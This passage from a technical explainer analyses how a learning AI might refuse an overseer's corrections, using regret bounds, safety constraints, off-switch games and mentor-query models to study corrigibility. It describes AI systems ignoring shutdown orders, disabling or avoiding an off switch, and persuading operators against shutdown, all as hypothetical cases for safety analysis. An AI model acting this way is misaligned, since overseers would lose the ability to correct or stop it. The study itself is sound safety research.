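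Arora and colleagues note that a learner can achieve low regret either by doing well or by making the alternatives look bad. They describe an algorithm that searches for an action after which the adversary always assigns the maximum loss, whatever the learner does next. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its regret constant and learns nothing useful.

### Policy regret

*Policy regret* compares the learner with what would have happened if it had behaved differently throughout, including the other player's changed reactions. Let *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ) be the AI's payoff in round *t*, given everything it has done up to and including that round. Its policy regret is

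$$P_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

External regret uses *u*ₜ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *a*) in the first sum, so it changes only the current action, not the history. The two regrets are equal when the overseer is oblivious. In the example, always refusing has a policy regret of 699.2, and always deferring has a policy regret of zero.

A bound on policy regret also limits refusals here, even though the payoff gap within each round has the wrong sign. Each refusal gains the AI 0.1, and each restricted round loses it 0.8. Every refusal, except one in the last round, has a restricted round directly after it. An AI that refuses *N* times therefore earns less than one that always defers by at least 0.8(*N* − 1) − 0.1*N*, which gives

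$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[P_T] + 0.8}{0.7}.$$

This holds whether the restriction lasts for one round or forever. The AI can still gain by refusing in the final round, because the overseer has no later round in which to respond. An AI that defers for 999 rounds and then refuses earns 1,000.1, slightly more than one that always defers.

### Why the overseer's memory matters

The remaining problem is to find a learning rule with low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove that no rule achieves this against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary works out which action the learner is most likely to take first. If the learner takes that action, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does; otherwise, it never loses anything. With two actions, the learner has at least an even chance of taking the penalized one, so it loses about *T*/2 on average, while always taking the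 other action would have lost nothing. The learner's external regret is zero, because its choices after the first round make no difference.

This adversary resembles the unforgiving overseer when the AI is likely to start by refusing. If the AI is likely to start by deferring, the adversary is an overseer who punishes deference forever, which no sensible overseer would do. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI that defers to a sensible overseer, and designers who know that deferring is safe can build that knowledge in. But the theorem does show that an AI without this knowledge can't reliably get it by experiment.

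The result changes if the adversary is *m-memory-bounded*, which means that the payoffs in each round depend only on the learner's current action and its last *m* actions. Arora and colleagues then convert an ordinary learning rule into one with low policy regret by grouping the rounds into batches. The learner repeats one action throughout a batch, and the rule underneath treats the batch as a single round with the average payoff. After the first *m* rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing except the current action, so the payoffs are what they would have been if the learner had always taken that action. If the ordinary rule has regret *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds and the batch length τ is greater than *m*, policy regret is at most

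$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the ordinary regret with every round counted τ times. The second covers the start of each batch, when the adversary may still be reacting to the learner's choices in the previous batch, and the third covers an incomplete final batch. If ordinary regret grows as *T*^*q*, the best batch length gives policy regret of order *T*^(1/(2−*q*)). All the rates below are for a learner that sees only its own payoffs.

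| Problem | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of actions | *T*^(1/2) | *T*^(2/3) |
| A continuous range of actions with linear losses | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(3/4) |
| Choosing a set of items with submodular losses (each item adds less as the set grows) | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(3/4) |
| A continuous range of actions with convex losses | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(4/5) |

In these results, policy regret includes a factor of *m* + 1. If the learner knows *m*, it can choose a better batch length, and a stronger algorithm reduces regret in the linear case to *T*^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The 2012 paper left open whether the rates could be improved. Dekel and others proved in 2014 that *T*^(2/3) is the best possible rate with this feedback for a fixed number of actions.

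The overseer in the example has unlimited memory. An overseer with limited memory restricts the AI only if the AI has refused within the last *m* rounds. The table applies the bound to Exp3 over a million rounds, with the batch length chosen to suit *m*. Exp3 is the version of Hedge for a learner that sees only the payoffs it receives.

| Length of restriction (*m*) | Batch length | Refusals allowed |
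|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 74 | 5% of rounds |
| 10 rounds | 345 | 11% |
| 100 rounds | 1,603 | 24% |
| 1,000 rounds | 7,442 | 53% |

An AI with no external regret would refuse nearly every time against any of these overseers, so policy regret is an improvement. But the permitted refusal rates fall slowly, dropping only to a tenth when the horizon is a thousand times longer. Learning in batches also makes the AI experiment in long runs. When restrictions last ten rounds, it would refuse 345 times in a row to learn the reward from refusing.

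### When the overseer also has something to gain

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that external and policy regret can conflict. In its example, the learner gets 1/2 if its last two actions were the same and it repeats them, 1 if they were the same and it switches, and 0 if they differed. The learner can do no better than repeating one action, which earns 1/2 per round. With the history held fixed, switching would have earned 1 each time, so its external regret is half a point per round. A learner that alternates between two actions gets nothing after the first two rounds but has almost no external regret, because no other action would have earned anything given the same history. The paper proves that, against this adversary, any sequence of actions with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. The overseer who imposes a restriction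 after each refusal creates the same conflict.

Arora and colleagues argue that real opponents, unlike that adversary, usually have goals of their own. They prove that the conflict disappears when both players use *stable* no-regret rules, which change little if the other player's last *m* moves change. Hedge and Exp3 qualify, provided *m* grows more slowly than √*T*. Each player's policy regret is then at most its external regret plus a term for how much the other player's behaviour could have changed.

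This reassurance is limited because it depends on an overseer who hardly reacts. Suppose the overseer in the monitoring game from the first section runs Hedge with a horizon of 10,000 rounds and currently monitors half the time. If the AI's last ten deferrals had been refusals, the overseer would monitor about 52% of the time instead. An overseer who restricts an AI after one refusal is far from stable, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of reaction most likely to deter refusals. The theorem's version of policy regret also changes only the AI's last *m* actions, so it doesn't compare the AI with one that had a different record from the start.

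Low policy regret on both sides also doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes. Arora and colleagues show that it leads to a *policy equilibrium*, in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action, taking the other's reaction into account. Policy equilibria include every coarse correlated equilibrium and some other outcomes as well, so the monitoring game's earlier outcome, with refusals in a quarter of rounds, remains possible.

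Minimising policy regret allows better outcomes than minimising external regret. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Players who minimise external regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, get 0.6 each, even though their external regret grows in proportion to *T*.

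To account for such strategies, Liu and colleagues define *repeated policy regret*, which compares the learner with strategies that may react to history and change over time. They prove that this regret can be sublinear only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and both that strategy and the opponent have imperfect memories.

Limiting an overseer's memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough to satisfy the 2012 condition, because the overseer can store information in its own moves. For example, an overseer might look only at the previous round and impose a restriction if the AI refused or was restricted in that round. A single refusal then leads to permanent restriction, so the payoffs still depend on a refusal long ago.

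Liu and colleagues therefore assume that memory fades exponentially. Once the last *L* rounds are fixed, older events can change the probability of any move by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(*L*+1)), where γ is below 1. With γ = 1/2 and *L* = 10, older events can raise the probability by only about 0.05%. But the condition also applies with *L* = 0, where it limits how much the overseer can react to the entire record. At γ = 1/2, the record can at most double the probability of a restriction, so an overseer who never restricts an AI with a clean record can never restrict any AI.

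One of their efficient algorithms, which measures regret against changes in a single round, requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. Under that limit, an overseer who restricts an AI with a clean record 10% of the time can restrict one that always refuses at most 11.4% of the time. This rules out a strong deterrent, which is part of what makes efficient learning possible here. Another algorithm works directly on repeated policy regret, but needs opponents who change their strategies slowly.

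### Faster learning about a predictable overseer

A better rate is possible if the overseer follows one fixed rule that the AI can learn. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that policy regret over *T* episodes can then grow as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on *T*. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and each player sees only part of the situation. The adversary responds to the learner's last *m* policies, and a small change in policy changes the response only slightly. This improves on *T*^(2/3) because the 2014 lower bound allows payoffs to change arbitrarily from round to round, while the learner can predict a fixed reaction rule better as data accumulate.

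The algorithm keeps every model of the world and the adversary that fits the data reasonably well. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of these models and follows it for *m* − 1 episodes without recording data, so that the adversary can settle into its response. It then collects data under the same policy for up to twice as many episodes as in the previous stage, stopping early if the data contradict the model. An AI that learned about its overseer this way would try refusing whenever refusing would work best under some plausible model.

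Arora extends the result to memory that never ends but fades by a factor of γ per episode. The learner must then wait about ln(2*T*)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change of policy. For *T* = 1,000,000 episodes, the wait is about 145 episodes at γ = 0.9, 1,450 at γ = 0.99 and 14,500 at γ = 0.999. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead limits the size of the reaction. The adversary may remember everything, as long as its total reaction to the learner's past stays within order √*T*. A permanent restriction also breaks this condition. Over 1,000 rounds, one early refusal lowers the AI's later payoffs by about 800 in total, compared with a √*T* of about 32.

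### Heaven or Hell

All of these conditions let the learner recover from a mistake. Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory to earlier work on environments that allow rapid recovery, where a learner can also do well in the long run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which recovery is impossible. An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later reward is high, and the other leads to Hell, where every later reward is low. The agent can't leave either place, and it can't know in advance which action leads where.

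Suppose rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the agent takes the first action with probability *p*. If that action leads to Hell, the agent loses *p*(*T* − 1) on average compared with the right choice. If the other action leads to Hell, it loses (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1). Whatever *p* is, at least one of these losses is (*T* − 1)/2 or more. The agent can only learn where an action leads by trying it, and by then the information is useless. Caution alone doesn't help, because the action the agent avoids might be the one that leads to Heaven.

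A learner that has gone to Hell can still have zero regret if the comparison starts from its current state, because all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues call this defining regret relative to prior errors, and they identify it in several earlier guarantees for learning in changing environments. They instead start the agent and the comparison policy from the same initial state and let each follow its own path. If the agent goes to Hell and the comparison policy goes to Heaven, the agent's regret is *T* − 1.

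They then split this regret into two parts. *State-based regret* measures how much worse the agent's situations are than those the other policy would have reached, assuming that policy's actions in both. *Action-based regret* measures how much worse the agent's own actions are in the situations it did reach. For the AI that always refuses in the permanent-restriction example, compared with one that always defers, the figures are

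$$\underbrace{(1{,}000 - 200.8)}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{(200.8 - 300.8)}_{\text{action-based}} = 799.2 - 100 = 699.2.$$

The 200.8 is what deferring would have earned with the restriction in place from round 2. External regret includes only the action-based part, in which refusing looks like a gain of 100, and omits the loss of 799.2 from ending up under restriction.

Other guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Some assume that the agent is periodically reset to its starting state. In oversight, a reset would have to undo everything the refusal changed. Wiping a datacentre restores the machines, but it doesn't retrieve information that has already left or change what people now believe. Other guarantees assume a *communicating* environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. This would mean that an AI could always regain the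 overseer's trust and the overseer could always regain control. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They instead let the agent ask a mentor before it acts.

Policy regret has another weakness when the lasting damage is to the overseer instead of the AI. It accounts for the overseer's reaction to refusals, which protects the overseer only while they can still react. Suppose the first refusal disables the off switch, and the AI then earns 1.1 per round for refusing, with nobody able to restrict it. Over 1,000 rounds, always refusing earns 1,100 and always deferring earns 1,000, so the AI that always refuses has no policy regret.

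### How long overseers react

The positive results assume that overseers have a short or fading memory, without testing whether humans do. Some human reactions plausibly fit this assumption. If an AI ignores a correction to a draft report, for example, its user may check the next few drafts more closely and then relax. Other reactions last longer. Developers may retrain the AI or withdraw it from service, and an organisation may write a new rule that staff follow long after everyone has forgotten the incident. Such a rule works like the overseer with one round of memory, who renews a restriction each round because it was in place the round before.

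An overseer could shorten its reaction by restricting the AI for a fixed period and then restoring its permissions in full. In the example, even a one-round restriction after each refusal makes deferring the better long-run policy, and it gives a much tighter bound on refusals than a 1,000-round restriction. But this works only for refusals whose damage the overseer can tolerate, because restoring permissions gives the AI another chance to refuse, and a learner that relies on trial and error will use some of those chances. After a serious refusal, an overseer would have good reason to make the restriction permanent, which contains the AI but gives it no chance to learn from the mistake.

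Developers could let the AI learn about permanent restrictions in simulation, where they can undo every refusal, so that it knows the consequence before it faces a real overseer. Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in controlled settings alone is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in deployment that it did not meet in training. An AI that had learned in simulation to defer to one kind of correction might still have to guess what would happen if it refused another.

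## Constraints that must hold in every round

Since a regret bound can't rule out any particular refusal, designers may instead require the AI to keep safety costs within a limit while it learns. The protection this gives depends on whether the limit applies to the total across all rounds or to each round separately.

### Three kinds of constraint

Let *c*ₜ be the expected safety cost of the AI's behaviour in round *t*, and let α be the highest cost the designers permit. If refusing has a cost of 1 and deferring has a cost of 0, *c*ₜ is the probability that the AI refuses in that round.

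A *long-term constraint* lets safe rounds offset unsafe ones. It limits

$$\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t-\alpha)\Big]_+,$$

where [*x*]₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. A *hard cumulative constraint* adds up only the excesses, so a safe round can't make up for an unsafe one. It limits

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t-\alpha\big]_+.$$

A *per-round constraint* requires every round to be safe, with probability at least 1 − δ:

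$$\Pr\big(c_t\le\alpha \text{ for every } t\le T\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Suppose α is 0.1, and the AI refuses in round 4 of ten and defers in the other nine, each time with certainty.

| Constraint | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 | No violation |
| Hard cumulative | 0.9 + 9 × 0 | Violation of 0.9 |
| Per-round | 1 is above 0.1 in round 4 | Broken |

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, consider offsetting unreasonable for real-world uses such as self-driving cars.

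A per-round constraint can still permit refusals, because it limits only an expected value. An AI that refuses with probability 10% in each of ten rounds satisfies all three constraints, yet it has a 65% chance of refusing at least once. Over 10,000 rounds at the same rate, it would refuse about 1,000 times, more than the 833 refusals that the Hedge bound allows at a payoff gap of 0.2.

### How a safe-set method works

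Research on per-round constraints often uses a *constrained Markov decision process*. The AI plays a series of episodes, each with several steps. At every step, its action affects its reward, its safety cost and the state it reaches next. Each episode counts as one round, and its expected safety cost must stay within a limit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from a policy that the designers already know to be safe with room to spare. In each episode, the AI then goes through five steps:

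1. It uses past episodes to estimate rewards, safety costs and the effects of actions. Each estimate has a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the AI has tried that action in that state.
2. It adds a multiple of this margin to each estimated cost, so that costs look worse than they probably are.
3. It finds all the policies that stay within the limit under these pessimistic costs. They form the estimated safe set.
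4. It picks the policy in this set with the highest reward under optimistic estimates, which favour actions it has rarely tried.
5. It runs that policy for one episode and updates its estimates. As the margins of error shrink, the safe set widens.

At the start, even the known policy may look unsafe under pessimistic estimates. The AI runs it anyway until the pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no episode exceeds the limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, regret is of order √*T* divided by the known policy's safety margin.

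The AI can learn about an untested policy safely by running it only some of the time. Stradi and colleagues give an explicit rule for this. Let *s* be the known policy's cost and *q* the pessimistic cost of the new one. If *q* is above the limit, the AI runs the known policy with probability

$$p=\frac{q-\alpha}{q-s}$$

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most *ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which equals α.

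Suppose an AI's old routine leads it to refuse in 2% of rounds, and the limit is 10%. A faster routine would lead it to refuse in 5%, but that rate is unknown at first, so the AI must allow for a rate of 100% and can use the new routine in only about 8% of rounds. Once its pessimistic estimate of that rate falls to 30%, it can do so in 29%. With a horizon of a million rounds, δ = 0.01 and the margin of error that Stradi and colleagues use, the AI needs about 49,000 rounds before it can use the new routine freely, assuming that its estimate of the new routine's rate is accurate throughout.

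### What the guarantee assumes

The AI needs a safe policy before it has learned anything. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret and stay safe in every round, even in simple problems. They argue that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. Always deferring is such a policy if the constraint only limits refusals. It may not be if the constraint also covers other harms, because shutting down an AI that controls medical equipment could be dangerous.

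Without a known safe policy, the guarantees are weaker. Liu and colleagues keep the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, *T*, but they let rounds under the limit offset rounds over it. Stradi and colleagues achieve a constant total without offsetting if a policy with some safety margin exists. If the only safe policies are exactly at the limit, the total grows as √*T* instead. An AI could also get its early information from a mentor.

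The AI must also observe its safety costs. If a log misses half of all refusals, a routine that refuses in 15% of rounds appears to refuse in 7.5%, and the AI will wrongly add it to the safe set. The costs must follow fixed probabilities too. Stradi and colleagues allow arbitrary changes in the task losses but not in the safety costs, so their guarantee doesn't cover a routine that becomes more dangerous after the AI has tested it.

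Each episode also begins with a reset, which rules out refusals whose effects last beyond the episode, and the number of states must be small. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safety margin of 1, the main term in Liu and colleagues' regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 100 billion episodes, even without its constants and logarithms.

A very strict limit leaves the AI little room to learn. Suppose the limit is one in a million per round, the known policy always defers, and the AI knows nothing about a new routine. The mixing rule then lets the AI try the routine with probability one in a million per round, so it has only about a 1% chance of trying it even once in 10,000 rounds.

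### Conformal decision theory

*Conformal decision theory* needs no fixed probabilities, but it controls only an average. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) introduced the method and tested it in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing. A single number λ sets how cautious the AI is. After each round, the controller observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

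where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. A loss above the target makes the AI more cautious, and a loss below it makes the AI less cautious.

The method requires the decision rule to be *eventually safe*. If λ stays at or above some level λ_safe for *K* rounds, the average loss over those rounds must be no higher than the target. Adding up the updates shows that the total loss above target equals the total change in λ divided by η. Since λ can't rise far beyond λ_safe, the total loss can't rise far above target. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) states the resulting bound. If larger values of λ mean more caution, it is

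$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_1+K\eta}{\eta T}.$$

Suppose a refusal has a loss of 1, the target is 10%, η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and *K* is 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound permits 111 refusals. Each refusal raises λ by 0.09 and each deferral lowers it by 0.01, so the ten-round record with one refusal leaves λ where it began. The constraint is long-term because nine deferrals fully offset one refusal. A long run of deferrals makes the AI less cautious until it refuses again.

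With a target of zero, λ never falls, and the bound permits at most 11 refusals, however many rounds there are. The bound requires the cautious settings to prevent refusals completely, and the AI still learns from refusals it has already made.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the method to weaker overseers who restrain a stronger AI. Its guarantee also concerns a long-run rate.

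### Hard-coded shutdown

Designers could instead remove the AI's option to refuse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why this might be necessary even for an AI that tries to learn what a human wants, like the robot in the off-switch game.

In Carey's supervision game, the AI can take a modest action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the human advises the AI. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human advises. In 5% of games the AI has this error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the game is worth −1.05 on average.

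An off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to shut down when it is pressed. A faulty AI expects a utility of 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. The usual argument for deference fails here because it assumes that the AI reasons correctly about what the human values.

If the designers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the modest action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. A working AI then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0. The average is 0.9, so the game has positive value again.

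This gain disappears if the faulty AI can reach its goal without passing through a state where the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes a working AI shut down too, and the game is then worth nothing. Another option is to give the AI as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing once it reaches the switch, but then trivial details determine whether it avoids the switch. It won't if avoiding the switch is slightly worse for it, but it will if it can reuse the switch's parts for a small gain.

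Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. If the AI learns, designers must exclude open refusals and every action that disables or avoids the module. If they miss one that yields more reward than shutting down, a no-regret AI that tries it will learn to use it.

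### Putting deference ahead of the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, lets the AI refuse correction but makes refusal unattractive. The design is *lexicographic*, like dictionary order, where a later letter matters only if the earlier ones match. The AI maximises a weighted sum of five components, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. The weights in the table are illustrative.

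| Component | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | *w*₁ = 100 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if unchanged, down to −1 | *w*₂ = 60 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | *w*₃ = 50 |
| Low impact | 0 for no side effects, down to −1 | *w*₄ = 40 |
| Task | Between −*B* and *B* | *w*₅ = 1 |

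Besides decreasing from top to bottom, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1>w_3+\tfrac12w_4+Bw_5,\qquad w_3>\tfrac12w_4+Bw_5,\qquad w_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,w_5,$$

where |*c*_min| is the size of side effect that the task must not outweigh. The example weights meet these conditions for *B* = 1 and |*c*_min| = 0.1.

If the AI waits for approval instead of acting, the deference component adds 200 to its total. The other components can reduce this by at most 142 (100 + 40 + 2), so waiting always scores at least 58 more. This holds even if the human is irrational or the AI has private information. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and minimises side effects.

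The conversion from regret to refusals requires a payoff gap between waiting and every refusal, and the difference of 58 provides one. The components can vary over a range of about 400, so the gap is only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI that learned these payoffs with Hedge wouldn't be optimal from the start, and could refuse up to 1,154 times in 10,000 rounds.

Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned reward for any possible history, and let ε_ctrl be how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one. The chance that the AI acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or causes a side effect in a single round is at most

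$$\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where Δ₁ = 2*w*₁ − 2*w*₃ − *w*₄ − 2*Bw*₅, Δ₂ = 2*w*₃ − *w*₄ − 2*Bw*₅ and Δ₃ = |*c*_min|*w*₄ − 2*Bw*₅. The example weights give 58, 58 and 2. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, even a perfect planner would need a reward model accurate to within about 0.005, on a scale about 400 wide. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst error, which is much harder to establish for a neural network.

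The result for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each Δ to be greater than 2*B*_max γ/(1 − γ), where *B*_max is the sum of the first four weights plus *Bw*₅, and γ is the factor by which the AI discounts each later round. The weights can meet this condition and keep their required order only if γ is below 1/11. The AI must value the next round at less than a tenth of the present one, which rules out most planning.

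The bound on failure also includes a factor of 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/12, this factor is about 5.6 billion after ten rounds. It grows because late mistakes hardly affect a discounted total, so even a nearly optimal policy may make them.

Two other parts of the theorem also give little assurance. The first bounds the chance that a meter of lost control, which runs from 0 to 1, exceeds a level *x* within *T* rounds. Even if the AI commits none of the failures above, this bound is exp(−*x*²/2*T*), which is at least 95% for ten rounds. The second guarantees that humans benefit overall, provided that they stop harmful actions and that shutdown does no harm on average. Nayebi notes that this guarantee is informative if the expected task value of each safe round is at least *B*. But *B* is the most that a round can be worth, and at that value the permitted error is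 zero.

### What a regret bound adds

If refusal isn't among the AI's choices, the AI never refuses, however badly it learns. Similarly, Stradi and colleagues use only the cost estimates and the mixing rule to prove that their mixing method is safe. In these designs, safety comes from the constraint, not the regret bound, which describes only how well the AI does its task.

The case where Stradi and colleagues start without a known safe policy is a partial exception. They find one by running two no-regret algorithms against each other. One chooses policies that reduce violations, and the other picks the constraint that the AI is violating most. The regret of both algorithms determines how many potentially unsafe episodes the search takes.

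Even where a regret bound does no safety work, it can show how much performance the AI loses by learning safely. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out this loss in terms of two margins. Let *d* be the safety margin of the known policy, and let ρ be the largest margin that any policy has. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, staying within the limit throughout. It then uses that policy as its safe fallback while it learns the task. Apart from constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, its regret is at most

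$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

Suppose *d* is 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and there are a million rounds. The original bound for the mixing method was of order √*T*/*d*², or 10 million, which is useless because regret can't exceed one million here. Zuo and Stradi's improved analysis of that method lowers the bound to √*T*/*d*, or 100,000, and their new algorithm lowers it to about 11,000.

They also prove that no algorithm that respects the constraint in every round can improve on this dependence on *T*, *d* and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. For example, an action that does the task well might have a safety cost exactly at the limit in one world and slightly above it in another. If the difference is of order 1/√*T*, the AI can't reliably tell the two worlds apart within *T* rounds, so it must hold back in both, even though the action is allowed in the first.

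For refusals, this bound conflicts with a strict limit. No policy can have a safety margin above α, because a refusal probability can't be negative. The bound is therefore below *T* only if α is above roughly 1/√*T*. An α that large permits at least about √*T* refusals over the horizon, which is no better than an ordinary regret bound when the payoff gap is large.

The regret bound also leaves out the value lost to the constraint itself, because it compares the AI only with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. In the earlier example of an AI that deletes files, always waiting for approval was worth 1 per round and the best joint plan was worth 7/4. An AI that must always wait would get 7,500 less than that plan over 10,000 rounds, even if it had no regret against the best policy that waits. Designers need to know both the regret and this loss to judge whether a constraint is worthwhile.

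### Enforcing a constraint in a trained network

Designers can delete refusal from the list of actions in a formal model, but a language model produces text and commands, and refusal isn't a separate item among its outputs. Engineers can put a program between the model and its tools that discards forbidden commands and stops the model when the overseer orders it. This works for commands the program can recognise. Recognising a message the model writes to talk an operator out of a shutdown, or ordinary-looking code that later disables the program, is much harder. Workarounds of these kinds defeat hard-coded shutdown in Carey's game.

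Another approach is to train the constraint into the model. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests a signal for each component. The probability the model assigns to stopping would measure deference, checks against retrieved documents would measure truthfulness, and changes in the model's internal representations would measure side effects. An ordinary reward model trained on human or AI feedback would score the task. However, the model then has only a learned tendency to defer, which depends on how accurate these signals are and how well training optimises them. Nayebi reports that the signals for truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours would need richer data. He called the framework implementable in the 2025 version, but the February 2026 version says it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models.

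Testing the finished system can't guarantee that it will always obey the constraint either. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever break the constraint. According to the paper, a randomised algorithm can efficiently check this for a limited number of steps. But the check needs a complete description of the AI and its environment, and nobody has one for a system that deals with people.

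## Bounding the total chance of catastrophe by asking for help

Safe-set methods need a policy that designers already know is safe. An AI without such a policy can instead ask a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows it what to do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that asks at the right times can keep its total chance of causing a catastrophe close to the mentor's while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

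### The model

In each round, the agent receives an input *x*ₜ, a list of *n* numbers that describes its situation. It then either picks an action *y*ₜ or queries the mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, so a query reveals the action π^m(*x*ₜ), which then takes effect. As in the earlier discussion of multiplied payoffs, μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*. Regret is the difference between two products:

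$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The first product is the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* rounds without a catastrophe, and the second is the agent's. If these are 99% and 97%, the regret is 0.02. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to go to zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor to go to zero, so that the agent gradually stops depending on the mentor.

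The agent never observes its payoffs. In practice it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely one was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's actions.

In slides for a 2025 conference, Plaut and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two products instead. This makes little difference when the mentor is almost always safe, but is stricter otherwise. If the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 2% and the agent's is 0.1%, the ordinary regret is 0.019, while the logarithmic regret is about 3.

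### Local generalization

To know when to ask, the agent must be able to carry over what it has learned from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is almost as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. For some constant *L*, and for all inputs *x* and *x*′,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

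where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If *L* is 1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, copying the mentor's action from *x*′ adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk at *x*.

Whether this holds depends on how the inputs describe the world. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would break the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to measure how far the current input is from certain past ones, but it doesn't need to know *L* or build such a description itself. An *out-of-distribution detector*, a program that scores how unfamiliar an input is, can make this measurement.

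Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show it could not do even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, a range it divides into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict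 the right action in the next.

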